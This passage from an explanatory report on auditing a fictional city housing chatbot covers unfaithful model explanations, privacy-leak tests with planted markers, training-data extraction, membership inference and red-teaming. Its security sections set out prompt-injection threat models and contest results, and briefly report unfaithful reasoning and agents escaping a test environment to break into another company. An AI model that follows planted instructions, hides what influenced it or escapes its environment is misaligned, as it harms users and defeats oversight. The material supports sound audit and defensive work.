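| Social bias | 0.75 (0.42 to 1.00) | 0.56 (0.24 to 0.86) | 0.62 (0.28 to 0.91) |
| Medical | 0.50 (0.18 to 0.77) | 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) | 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59) |

The intervals are too wide to rank the models, but individual cases show explanations that left out factors affecting the answers. GPT-3.5 chose a female candidate for a nursing job 74% of the time, and still chose the woman 70% of the time after the researchers swapped the two candidates' sexes. Its explanations mentioned age, traits and skills but never sex. On one medical question, the patient's mental state on arrival had the largest effect on Claude's answer, but its explanations never mentioned it.

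An explanation can also hide the effect of a model's safety training. One question described a rich man and a low-income man at a bake sale and asked which was incompetent. The two GPT models nearly always declined to choose, with the explanation that the question was ambiguous. When the researchers removed the men's wealth, which made the question no clearer, both models often chose the man who had asked for help. The mention of wealth had apparently triggered their safety training.

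An outside auditor needs many queries to use this method. A tenant's case with five facts needs six versions, and collecting 50 responses to each version takes 300 queries, so the fictional auditor could examine only six cases.

Auditors can also plant an influence and check whether the model mentions it. A 2025 Anthropic study found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 often failed to mention what had influenced them, acknowledging some kinds of hint as little as 25% of the time. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026) builds on that study. Young gave 12 open-weight reasoning models exam questions with misleading hints, such as a professor's opinion or a leaked answer, and examined 10,506 responses in which the model gave the wrong answer that the hint suggested.

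In 55% of these responses, words related to the hint appeared in the model's reasoning but not in its answer, and in another 12% they appeared in neither. A black-box auditor, who sees only the final answers, would therefore have found no trace of the hint in 67% of the responses. This figure is approximate because Young searched for keywords, which can miss paraphrases, and because some models might have chosen the same wrong answer without a hint. *Lie to Me* (2026), a companion study of the same models, instead used a language model to judge the reasoning and found that the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 70% of cases overall, but in only 40% for the worst model.

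### Explanations that help predict behaviour

An incomplete explanation can still be useful. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, had 18 models answer questions such as whether a patient had heart disease, and explain their answers. Five models then predicted how each of the 18 would answer a similar question with one or two facts changed, first without the explanation and then with it. The researchers measured the gain in accuracy as a share of the largest possible gain:

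$$\text{gain} = \frac{\text{accuracy with} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, the gain is 30%, because 6 of the 20 possible percentage points were gained. Across 7,000 pairs of questions, the gains ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations helped on average. However, roughly 5% to 15% of explanations led all five predictors to the wrong answer. For example, GPT-5.2 let a car hit four men instead of swerving into four women and explained that it wouldn't intervene when the numbers were equal, but it swerved when the researchers swapped the sexes.

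Most of the gain didn't depend on a model explaining itself. Mayne and colleagues replaced models' explanations with ones from models in a different family that had given the same answer, for example using a Claude model's explanation in place of a GPT-5 model's. The gain fell by only 2 to 4 percentage points. They interpret this drop as evidence that models have some knowledge of themselves that outsiders lack.

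Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, found no such advantage. When they trained models to predict how edits to a prompt would change the models' own behaviour, a different model given the same training data predicted it equally well. They also trained models to explain their own unexpected behaviour, such as coding mistakes. These explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because they confidently described effects that often didn't occur. Mayne and colleagues' results may be more favourable because they mostly used standard classification tasks, where sensible reasons are easier to guess.

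### Why one explanation proves nothing

A tenant usually receives only one decision and one reason for it. Le Merrer and Trédan (2019) prove in *The Bouncer Problem* that this is never enough to expose a service that hides its real reason. They compare such a service to a nightclub bouncer who turns people away because of their skin colour but invents a different reason.

Suppose the fictional city secretly set its chatbot to refuse tenants from one postcode. To hide this, the chatbot can justify each refusal with a rule that ignores postcodes but would also refuse that tenant. Such a rule always exists, because a rule can refuse that tenant and nobody else. In fact, exactly half of all possible yes-or-no rules that ignore postcodes refuse any given tenant, since every rule that refuses them has an opposite that accepts them. The chatbot can tell one tenant that their income is too high and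 the next that their complaint is too old, and both reasons will fit the facts.

An application's explanations can be false even if the company is honest. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives* (2026), language models explained another system's predictions, some of which were about bank customers. When nothing in the prompt seemed to support an unfavourable prediction, the models sometimes invented a reason.

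Comparing many decisions can expose a false explanation. Le Merrer and Trédan look for an "incoherent pair", two people who match on every legitimate fact but get different decisions. If a service follows fixed rules, such a pair exists if and only if the service uses a forbidden fact. Finding a pair therefore proves that the service used a forbidden fact, but failing to find one doesn't prove that it didn't.

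Le Merrer and Trédan trained small neural networks on the records of 1,000 German bank customers to see how hard it would be to find a conflict. They then swapped four customer attributes (employment, sex and marital status, age, and foreign-worker status). Swapping all four changed the credit decision in 4.25% of cases, and swapping only sex and marital status changed it in 0.27%. At these average rates, a tester would need 107 pairs for a 99% chance of finding a conflict when swapping all four, and about 1,700 when swapping only sex and marital status. Le Merrer and Trédan's own estimates are higher, at 160 and 2,555.

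The search is harder with a language model because two identical requests can also get different decisions. If chance alone produces conflicts in 9% of pairs and a hidden factor raises this to 13.25%, the fictional auditor needs about 1,700 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting the increase. Half of the pairs must differ in that factor and half must be identical. This takes about 3,400 queries, more than the whole explainability phase. The auditor also has to guess which factor to change, and the city must not recognise the requests as a test.

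Even then, the comparison only exposes false reasons. Suppose the chatbot refused tenants who had lived in the city for less than five years and gave that as the reason. The explanation would be true and no incoherent pair would exist, even if the rule mainly excluded immigrants. The auditor would need a parity test, which compares results across whole groups, to discover that effect.

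## Probing for leaks of private data

Tenants who want an appointment with a legal adviser tell the fictional chatbot their income, and some will also mention debts, an illness or a violent partner. The auditor can use 2,000 queries to find out whether any of this, or anything in the city's complaint records, reaches people who have no right to it.

Language models easily make up plausible addresses and phone numbers, so a reply that looks like a leak may be made up. IMDA therefore separates the leakage rate, the share of requests that return real sensitive data, from the compliance rate, the share in which the application tries to supply it. A chatbot that agrees to give out a tenant's address and then invents one has complied without leaking. Its compliance is still a warning sign, because the chatbot might have given out the real address if it had found it.

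### Four sources of leaks

The city's documents and complaint records are the most obvious source of leaks. The search component may fetch a record that the user isn't allowed to see, or add private details that have nothing to do with the question. The auditor can check a suspicious reply against the original record. Without the original, the auditor can ask the same questions about tenants who don't exist. If the chatbot gives phone numbers for them as often as it does for real tenants, it is probably making the numbers up.

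The system prompt may contain confidential rules, the names of internal tools or even a password that a developer carelessly left there. To check whether a revealed prompt is real, the auditor can request it in several new conversations, since invented text tends to vary. A model can repeat the same invention, though, so it also helps to test whether the chatbot follows the prompt. If the prompt forbids recommending a certain charity, the auditor can ask about that charity, although only the operator's copy can confirm the wording.

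The model may also reproduce text from its training data, including personal details that the provider collected from the web. The auditor can search for a long passage of output online or in public collections of web text. A match shows that the text is real, but a short or common phrase may match by coincidence.

Other users' conversations can leak if the application mixes up two sessions, shares its memory between accounts, or reuses a stored reply meant for someone else. These leaks are the hardest to recognise because the auditor doesn't know what other users have typed.

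Ready-made tests are of limited use for finding leaks of private data. AI Verify Foundation's *Starter Kit Cookbooks* offer 100 privacy prompts, but IMDA warns that these don't directly test for leaks. No public test set can include the private records of a particular application. IMDA recommends using mostly targeted requests, which ask for specific information that the application can access, and a few general ones such as "Give me a credit card number".

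How well guardrails work can also depend on the language of the request. The testing firm Vulcan tested a manufacturer's internal chatbot for leaks of product specifications and system prompts, and IMDA reports that the chatbot's guardrails could pass in English but fail in Chinese. The fictional auditor should try every language that many tenants use. The auditor should also include legitimate requests, such as tenants' questions about their own complaints, to catch needless refusals.

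### Planted markers

A planted marker is a unique string that the auditor puts in one place and looks for in another. IMDA calls such strings canary phrases. The fictional auditor files an invented repair complaint under test account A, with a random nine-digit reference number and an unusual detail, such as a leak above a harpsichord. The auditor then logs in to account B and tries to get the chatbot to reveal the complaint. The unusual detail can still identify the complaint if the chatbot paraphrases it or a filter removes the number.

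The auditor first uses account A to ask about the complaint. If the chatbot can't find the complaint even for its owner, its absence from account B's replies doesn't show that the chatbot keeps account A's data private. The requests from account B must not contain the marker, because the chatbot might repeat it from the request.

If the number appears in account B, the leak is almost certainly real, because 2,000 random guesses would have only a one-in-500,000 chance of including the right nine-digit number.

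If the marker never appears in 2,000 attempts, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 0.15% on the leakage rate for that kind of attempt. Those attempts would use all the queries set aside for privacy tests. Using only 1,000 would leave the other 1,000 for testing documents, system prompts and training data, but would raise the bound to 0.3%.

The bound applies only to the kind of attempt tested. It doesn't cover a skilled attacker with a different approach, a fault that mixes up sessions only when thousands of tenants are online, or a marker in another place. To test for leaks between conversations, the auditor has to type a second marker into a chat from account A and look for it from account B.

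### Reproducing training text

In 2023, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues spent $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text (*Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*). They used unusual requests that made the model stop replying like a chatbot. To confirm that the passages were real training text, they searched nine terabytes of public web text for exact matches of at least 50 tokens (words or parts of words). They chose 50 tokens because news articles written after the web text was collected shared no more than 25 consecutive tokens with it, apart from direct quotations.

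They also checked 15,000 outputs for personal details such as email addresses and phone numbers, and found that 16.9% contained real details that the model had memorised. Of the outputs that appeared to contain personal details, 85.8% did.

An auditor who used ordinary requests would have found almost nothing, because only 0.02% of the tokens in the model's ordinary replies belonged to copied passages. When Nasr and colleagues gave the model the beginnings of 1,000 passages that it had already reproduced, it completed only 3.5% of them exactly and another 4% approximately. The attack was specific to that version of ChatGPT, but the result shows that a test that finds no leaks does not prove that a model has memorised nothing.

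More recent work has recovered whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues tried to extract 13 books from four commercial models, using only the models' replies. They supplied a short passage from the start of each book and counted only near-exact matches of at least 100 words. As a control, they tested a novel published after the models' training data ended, and none of the models could continue it.

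The researchers recovered 95.8% of the text of the first Harry Potter book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Most of the other experiments recovered no more than 10% of a book. These figures can't be used to rank the models, because the researchers used different settings for each and had to get past the safeguards of Claude and GPT-4.1. All four models date from 2025, so current ones may behave differently.

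GPT-4.1's 4.0% is also a poor measure of how much it had memorised. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, but Ahmed and colleagues could extract more memorised text by starting from later chapters and repeating refused requests. A refusal therefore doesn't show that a model hasn't memorised the text.

Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, went beyond black-box access by fine-tuning models. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o never reproduced more than 26 words in a row from any of 81 books. After fine-tuning on other books, the models produced runs of more than 460 words, which showed that the safeguards had hidden the memorised text without removing it.

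Their most striking claim, that the models could reproduce up to 85–90% of a book, is much less well supported. In *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*, Cooper (2026) objects that it counts matches as short as five words, whereas the usual minimum is 50 tokens, or about 37 words. The prompts were also detailed summaries of the text, which could give away some of its wording. Liu and colleagues' own figures support the first objection. When they tested authors whose books they hadn't used for fine-tuning, 77% of the words they counted were in runs of five to nine words, and only 6% were in runs of 50 or more. But the long runs are strong evidence of memorisation, and for *Coraline* they covered 69% of the book.

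*Extractable Memorization From First Principles* (Cooper, Swanberg and colleagues, 2026) separates memorisation from good guessing by running the same test on training texts and on comparable texts that the model can't have seen. In one experiment, OLMo 2 32B had to continue Wikipedia passages. It produced the next ten tokens exactly for 7.5% of passages from its training data and 1.8% of passages from outside it. About a quarter of the apparent memorisation was therefore predictable text.

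To test a single passage, they give it a score for how readily the model reproduces it, then score $N$ comparable new passages in the same way. The p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of new passages with at least the same score}}{N+1}$$

If a suspected passage scores higher than all 99 new passages, its p-value is 1%. Cooper and colleagues mostly calculate scores from the model's probabilities. A black-box auditor could instead count how often the model reproduces each passage in 20 attempts, but testing all 100 passages would take 2,000 queries. The less closely the new passages match the suspected one, the less reliable the result. A low score does not rule out memorisation, since the model may have memorised the passage without reproducing it in this test.

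### Guessing what was in the training data

Membership inference means trying to determine whether a text was in a model's training data, even if the model never reproduces it. *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) did this for models that classify data, such as hospital records. Membership itself can be private, because learning that someone's record was in a hospital's data reveals that they were a patient. Most methods for language models assume that a model gives higher probabilities to the words of text it was trained on, so they need grey-box access.

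Researchers usually measure the success of a membership inference attack by its AUC, the chance that it scores a text from the training data higher than one from outside it. Random guessing gives 0.5. *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five attacks on models with up to 12 billion parameters, and the AUC stayed below 0.6 for every kind of text except computer code. One reason is that the models see most of their enormous training data only about once. Another is that texts from outside the training data overlap with texts in it. About a third of all seven-word sequences in the outside Wikipedia articles also occurred in the training data.

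Duan and colleagues also explain that earlier studies looked more successful because they compared older texts from the training data with newer texts from outside it. A method could therefore do well by detecting a text's age.

*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024) argues that to fairly accuse a company of training on disputed text, an auditor has to show that the test rarely produces false positives. This requires knowing how the same model would behave if the company had left out the text, and an outsider can't retrain the model to find out.

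Comparing a published text with its unpublished drafts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose J.K. Rowling had chosen her hero's name at random between "Harry Potter" and "Leo Osborne". A model that wasn't trained on the books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have been trained on reviews, news and fan pages about him. An auditor using this test would wrongly conclude that the company had used the books.

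*On the Discredibility of Membership Inference Attacks* (Rezaei and Liu, 2022) describes how a company accused in court could discredit an auditor who relies on membership inference tests. These tests often mistake texts or images that resemble training data for the training data itself, and the company could demonstrate such mistakes. Counting similar items as training data doesn't make the tests reliable. *What Really is a Member?* (Mangaokar, Hooda and colleagues, 2025) shows that someone who can tamper with the training data can then make the tests do much worse than guessing.

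Defenders of membership inference have replied in three ways. The first is that earlier researchers used weak methods. In *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models*, Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues (2025) trained more than 4,000 comparison models and clearly beat guessing. But the AUC stayed below 0.7 under normal training conditions, and no outside auditor could afford to train that many models to test a commercial one.

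The second reply is to test many documents together. Puerto, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Up Membership Inference*, argue that weak evidence from each paragraph can add up, and *Excess Separability* (2026) agrees that whole datasets are much easier to detect than single texts. But Zhang and colleagues' objection still applies. If a newspaper's articles influenced thousands of other web pages, adding more of its articles to the test doesn't remove that influence.

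The third reply is that output probabilities aren't necessary. In *The Surprising Effectiveness of Membership Inference with Simple N-Gram Coverage*, Hallinan, Jung and colleagues (2025) give a model the beginning of a text and measure how much its continuations overlap with the real one. The AUC for GPT-3.5 reached 0.64 on Wikipedia articles, while GPT-4o was harder to test. The Wikipedia test again compared old articles with new ones, a weakness the researchers acknowledge.

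*OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, October 2026) compared 18 methods on texts matched for vocabulary and, where possible, for date and quality. The best methods reached an average AUC of 0.68, which is a real but weak signal. Deliberately mismatching the texts shifted AUCs by up to 0.42, so a poor comparison set can easily obscure that signal.

Zhang and colleagues accept three kinds of proof instead: long extracted passages, watermarks in the training text, and random markers. To make a marker, a document's owner picks a string at random from a large set and hides it in the document before publication. If the model wasn't trained on the document, the chance that the marker is among the $k$ strings the model rates most likely, out of $M$ in the set, is at most $k/M$. With 1,000 possible strings, the marker would rank in the top ten by luck at most 1% of the time. Ranking the strings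 requires the model's probabilities, so a black-box auditor can only wait for the marker to appear in a reply.

### What no query can show

An auditor can't tell from a chatbot's reply whether the operator archives the message, lets a contractor read it or saves it for training, because none of these changes the reply. IMDA's tests don't cover the protection of logs and stored data, though IMDA advises organisations to check it.

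Asking the chatbot doesn't establish how long messages are kept. If it answers that the city deletes them after 30 days, that answer may come from a real policy or be made up, and the chatbot has no access to the archive either way. Queries can occasionally reveal that the city or the provider broke a promise, but they can't confirm compliance.

| Question | What a reply could expose | What the auditor should ask to see |
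|---|---|---|
| How long do the city and the provider keep chats? | An old chat that reappears after its deletion date | Retention schedules, deletion logs and backup settings |
| Who reads them? | Normally nothing | Lists of people with access, and logs of each time someone opened a chat |
| Does anyone train on them? | A marker from a chat that appears in a later model's replies | The provider's contract, the account's data-sharing settings and records of training data |

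Reading these documents is outside-the-box access, which the auditor has to negotiate separately. The auditor needs logs to check whether the policies and contracts were followed. All of these records have to come from both the city and the provider, because deleting a chat from the city's servers doesn't delete the provider's copy.

The planted markers can also help check whether chats are deleted on time. Once the deletion date for account A's chat has passed, the auditor can ask staff at both organisations to search their logs and backups for its marker while the auditor watches. If they find the marker, somebody has kept the chat too long, even if the chatbot never repeated it.

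## Testing security by searching for failures as an attacker would

An attacker looks for any request that works, changes it each time it fails, and may need only one success. The fictional auditor uses the last 3,000 queries to search in the same way, instead of sampling ordinary questions as in the performance phase. A success proves that the chatbot has a weakness, but a failed search shows only that this auditor couldn't find one in those 3,000 queries. The result is therefore a lower bound on what a better attacker could do.

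*Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) shows how far such a result can fall short. The researchers wrote 100 scenarios in which a model carries out a task for a user and reads text from an attacker along the way. The attacker wins if the text gets the model to take a specific, unrelated action. Other models played the attacker and revised the text after each failure. The table shows the share of scenarios in which the attacker never won.

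| Model under attack | Gemini 3.8 Flash attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, 150 attempts | Gemini 4 Argon attacks, up to 320 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 100% | 87% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 73% | 34% | 10% |
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 11% | 3% | 1% |
| Kimi K3 | 7% | 5% | 1% |

Gemini 4 Argon resisted Gemini 3.8 Flash's attacks in all 100 scenarios. By the rule of three, its failure rate in similar scenarios would be below 3%, but only against attackers of the same skill. A copy of Gemini 4 Argon, given the same number of attempts, attacked it successfully in 13 scenarios.

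These results are for Gemini models without the defences that Google normally puts around them. The attacking model, GLM-5.3, succeeded in 89% of scenarios against the bare Gemini 3.6 Flash, but in only 6 of 80 against the commercial version with its defences on. The second test used different scenarios and only 25 attempts, so the defences may not account for the whole difference. Still, an auditor can't assume that an application is as easy to attack as its model.

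### Who attacks, and through which input

A threat model is a description of who might attack, which input they control, what they want and how much effort they can put in. The fictional auditor assumes that landlords can reply to repair complaints, and so starts with three attackers.

| Attacker | Input | Goal | Effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tenant | Chat window | An appointment they don't qualify for | An hour, no technical skill |
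| Violent former partner | Chat window | A tenant's new address | Weeks, with help from an AI model |
| Landlord | Reply attached to a complaint | The chatbot tells the tenant that the complaint is closed | An afternoon |

The tenant and the former partner use direct prompt injection, or jailbreaking, which means typing hostile requests into the application. The landlord uses indirect prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in something the application will read. The victim is a tenant who asks an innocent question, so a filter that checks only users' messages will miss the attack.

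To test for indirect injection, IMDA recommends listing the outside sources that the application reads, planting test instructions in them, and sending ordinary requests that make the application read them. The fictional auditor needs a landlord's account as well as a tenant's for this test. The auditor should also grade how well the chatbot does its normal job during the attack, because a chatbot that resists the landlord's instructions by refusing to discuss the complaint at all doesn't help the tenant.

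### What public competitions have found

Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, runs contests in which members of the public attack anonymised models for prize money. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one such contest, with 22 models in 44 simulated deployments, such as a shopping assistant and an assistant with access to medical records. From March 8 to April 6, 2025, almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts to get the models to break their rules, and more than 62,000 of the attempts succeeded.

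Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1% of the time and direct attacks 5.7%. The gap was wider for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. An auditor who tests only the chat window may therefore miss the attacks that are more likely to succeed.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a second contest, which covered only indirect attacks. To succeed, an attacker usually had to make the model take a harmful action and show no sign of it in its reply to the user. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attackers still achieved 13 of the 37 goals at least once against Claude Opus 4.5.

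An auditor also can't infer security from a model's general ability. *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition*, an account of the same contest by NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), notes that more capable models weren't consistently more robust. On a separate benchmark, *INFUSE* (2026), attacks succeeded more often against GPT-5 (26.3%) than against the much smaller GPT-5-Nano (8.4%).

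Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound because the attackers saw the whole conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while real attackers often know less. But the rates are not an upper bound for more skilled or persistent attackers. Successes kept rising roughly in proportion to attempts, with no sign that participants were running out of ideas.

The contest has become a regular event, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026. According to Kurakin and colleagues, attacks reused from the contest now succeed less than 1% of the time against recent Gemini models and some Claude models. This is progress, but it measures resistance to attacks written for other models. In January 2025, CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations* reported that the best existing attack succeeded 11% of the time against a new version of Claude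 3.5 Sonnet, while an attack developed for that version succeeded 81% of the time. An auditor can start with a public list of attacks but has to adapt them to the application.

### What an attack success rate counts

In the 2025 contest, about 3.4% of attempts succeeded. The paper gives an overall rate of 12.7%, probably because it divides successes by user sessions instead of attempts. Against every model, though, attackers succeeded at least once at each kind of rule-breaking they were aiming for.

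The fictional auditor could produce a similar range. Suppose the auditor chooses 100 goals and allows 30 attempts at each. If every attempt has an independent chance $p$ of success, the chance of reaching a goal at least once in $K$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^K$$

If each attempt succeeds independently with probability $p$ = 2% and the auditor makes $K$ = 30 attempts per goal, the chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 45%. The auditor could truthfully report a success rate of 2% per attempt or 45% per goal. Testing 10 goals with 300 attempts each, instead of 100 goals with 30 each, would use the same number of attempts and raise the rate per goal to 99.8%, although the chatbot would be no less secure.

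The formula also assumes that all goals are equally hard. If 20 goals have a 10% chance per attempt and the other 80 can't succeed, the average is still 2%, but the attacker achieves only about 19 goals. Real goals do differ this much. When CAISI tried each of five kinds of attack 25 times instead of once, the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If every attack had been equally likely to succeed, the rate would have reached almost 100%, so some attacks must have failed nearly every time. CAISI recommends reporting each goal separately, partly because getting a model to send a harmless email is much less serious than getting it to steal a user's files.

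Comparisons between studies often ignore the number of attempts. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, re-examined a comparison in which one attack method achieved 89% of its goals and another 31%. The first method's score was based on the most harmful of 392 replies per goal, while the second method had only one reply per goal. In their own experiment, they sent Llama 2 harmful requests 50 times each, without any attack technique, at a setting that made its replies more random. It complied at least once with 83% of the requests. The best of 17 attack methods in an earlier study had scored 88%, though with a different judge.

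Judges can distort the results too. Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that each fail half the time, and a judge that labels about 80% of each system's replies correctly. The measured failure rates can still be 60% and 46% if the judge tends to raise false alarms about one system and miss failures by the other. An LLM judge in *INFUSE* counted 19.6% of attacks as successful, while a rule-based check counted 15.4%.

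Repeated attempts make a false alarm much more likely. The fictional auditor's LLM judge wrongly flags 5% of good replies. If it graded 30 harmless replies to attacks on one goal, it would have a 79% chance of flagging at least one, so the auditor would report a successful attack on most of the goals where every attack had failed. A person therefore has to confirm every attack the judge flags as successful.

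Counting successes can also exaggerate how many weaknesses the auditor has found, so reports should count distinct techniques as well. Dziemian and colleagues identified 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers retrained a small model separately on attacks from each of two automated tools. One tool had found 7,132 working attacks and the other 4,282, but attackers then hijacked the model trained on the larger collection in 19 of 40 tasks, compared with 11 for the other. The researchers suspect that the larger collection mostly repeated a few tricks in new words. A difference of eight tasks could be due to chance, but the same pattern appeared in three of the four set-ups they tried.

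### What the report has to state

Readers can interpret an attack success rate only if they know how many attempts the auditor made at each goal, whether the attacker adapted to the replies, how skilled the attacker was, and who judged success. Skill is the hardest to describe. *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the top performer in Gray Swan's original contests was a lawyer from Melbourne with a talent for tricking models. The company's chief executive told Kahn that attacks on today's AI agents require more technical expertise and fewer people can carry them out. The auditor should therefore describe the testers' experience, the AI models that helped them, and what they knew about the application.

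For the fictional audit, the statement might be: "Two experienced testers, with help from an AI model, made up to 30 attempts at each of 100 goals. They saw only the chatbot's replies and changed their approach after each failure. They reached 45 goals with nine distinct techniques, and a housing lawyer and a security specialist confirmed every success." A list of the goals should follow, most serious first.

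Moving on after the first success at each goal saves queries. If each attempt has a 2% chance of success, the 100 goals take about 2,270 attempts on average, which leaves about 730 of the 3,000 queries. The auditor can use some of these to repeat the successful attacks, since an attack that worked once may not work again. The rest can go to more attempts at the most serious goals not yet achieved. Attacks that build up over several messages use the budget faster. At five messages per conversation, 30 queries allow six attempts.

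### Attacking without doing harm

The auditor can test most goals without involving real tenants. As in the privacy phase, the auditor uses one test account to try to extract invented details from another, rather than trying to obtain a stranger's address. The auditor puts the hidden instructions only in replies to their own invented complaints, where they won't enter a real tenant's chat, and deletes them afterwards.

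The auditor shouldn't use a successful attack to collect more records or get further into the city's systems. If a real person's data appears, the agreed rules on exposed data apply.

An auditor who uses an AI agent to attack must also keep control of the agent. The incident in which Claude Mythos 5 targeted a real software project began as an authorised test. In October 2026, Gray Swan launched a contest with $300,000 in prizes. The company uses simulated environments for the contest, checks whether agents can escape from them, and monitors what the agents do. Kahn reports that a human must direct each agent, and that Gray Swan bars anyone who ignores an agent's misbehaviour. Human testers may also need protection, because attacks can produce disturbing material. IMDA suggests limiting how long each tester is exposed to it.

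If the model seems to be at fault, the auditor should report the weakness to the model's provider as well as to the city. After the city fixes a weakness, the auditor tries the attack again with different wording, because a new filter may block only the text in the report.

The second contest is a useful model for what to publish once the agreed repair period ends. Dziemian and colleagues gave each participating developer the attacks on its own models and on open-weight models, and gave the full collection to CAISI and the UK's AISI. They published only 95 attacks, which had worked on an open-weight Qwen model but on no closed model. The fictional auditor can publish the goals, the counts and a general description of each technique.

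### Weaknesses that replies don't reveal

IMDA considers tests with hostile prompts necessary but not sufficient for security, because an application can also have ordinary software flaws, insecure connections to other systems or tampered data. The chatbot's replies don't show whether an attacker could break into the fictional city's server, who reads the chat logs, or what permissions the chatbot has. A chatbot that refuses to reveal other tenants' complaints may still be able to read all of them, in which case a single successful attack could expose every record.

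The auditor also can't tell whether the city would notice a real attack. A blocked account shows that a person or an automated system reacted, but if nothing happens, the staff may have missed the attack or recognised the audit and let it continue. To find out, the auditor can record the time of each attack and later ask the city for its security alerts from those days. The comparison is fair only if the officials who approved the audit didn't tell the security staff when to expect it.

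## Experiments that compare auditors with different access

The fictional auditor finished every phase with questions that the chatbot's replies couldn't answer. Casper and colleagues conclude from such gaps that black-box access is insufficient for a rigorous audit, while Cen and Alur argue that it is the minimum every auditor should have. Several teams have since tried to measure the benefit of further access by giving human or simulated auditors different levels of access to the same models.

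### What the two sides claim

A language model can receive too many different inputs for any auditor to test them all. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors have to guess which inputs are relevant, and will miss failures that ordinary test sets don't trigger, such as a backdoor (a hidden behaviour set off only by a particular trigger). The results also depend heavily on which questions the auditor chooses. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination and still reason in a biased way. For these reasons, and because black-box auditors can't isolate components or get reliable explanations, Casper and colleagues want auditors to have deeper access whenever an audit needs to be more rigorous.

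Brundage and colleagues similarly consider public information and products valuable but insufficient for assessing the companies that build the most advanced models. They propose four levels of assurance. The higher levels require more non-public information, and the top two aren't yet feasible.

Cen and Alur instead compare what an auditor can learn from each kind of evidence about the system people actually use. Models that share training data, a training procedure or an architecture can still differ widely in accuracy, fairness and robustness. An auditor who only reads about these three things can therefore spot obvious flaws but can't establish how the finished system behaves. The system's replies are direct evidence of its behavior. Cen and Alur liken black-box access to crash-testing a car, and access to the weights to crash-testing it and also inspecting every part.

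Even auditors with privileged access may not be able to query the model they are investigating. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) describes an investigation that took place after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating seven agreed questions, but they couldn't query the main model involved.

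Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always enough, so the real disagreement is about when an auditor needs more. They suggest treating the audit as a hypothesis test:

$$H_0: g(f) \le 0 \qquad H_1: g(f) > 0$$

Here $f$ is the system and $g(f)$ is the amount by which it exceeds the permitted limit. For the fictional chatbot's performance, $g(f)$ is the failure rate minus 5%. The auditor presumes that the chatbot complies ($H_0$) unless the evidence is strong enough to reject that hypothesis. An auditor can instead presume that the chatbot does not comply.

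In borderline cases, the verdict depends on whether the auditor presumes that the chatbot complies. If 138 of 3,000 replies are faulty, for example, the interval includes the 5% limit, so the evidence can't overturn either presumption. The presumption also affects how much access the auditor is likely to get. A city has a reason to offer logs and documents if it must prove its chatbot good enough, but to reveal as little as possible if it passes unless somebody proves otherwise.

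The test also helps show what access the auditor needs. New York City's bias audits compare the rates at which hiring tools select people from different groups. Cen and Alur doubt that measuring these rates requires more than querying the tool, but they expect some privacy audits to require more access.

### Trading queries against access

Goyal and colleagues simulated auditors by training small neural networks, called probes, to carry out three audit tasks. They varied how much of the audited model the probe could access, how many queries it could use, and its size, which represents the auditor's computing capacity. They ran every combination 64 times with different random choices and looked for combinations that gave equally good results. If a probe with many queries and little access does as well as one with few queries and more access, an auditor can trade one resource for the other.

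Goyal and colleagues trained 1,650 small classifiers on synthetic data to make yes-or-no decisions from five inputs, including a person's group. Another model, the probe, estimated the demographic parity gap between the two groups from 4 to 100 of a classifier's decisions. For probes with at least 10,000 parameters, more queries reduced the average error by 4 to 10 percentage points. A larger probe reduced it by 2 to 10 points, depending on the number of queries. Access to the classifier's raw score and all three of its hidden layers (the intermediate steps of its calculation) reduced it by only 1 to 3 points.

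This makes sense because the gap is the difference between two averages of the model's outputs, so an auditor can estimate it from those outputs. With 100 queries and a large probe, the decisions alone gave quite accurate estimates. The fictional auditor has 5,000 queries for fairness, so it would probably gain even less from seeing the model's internals.

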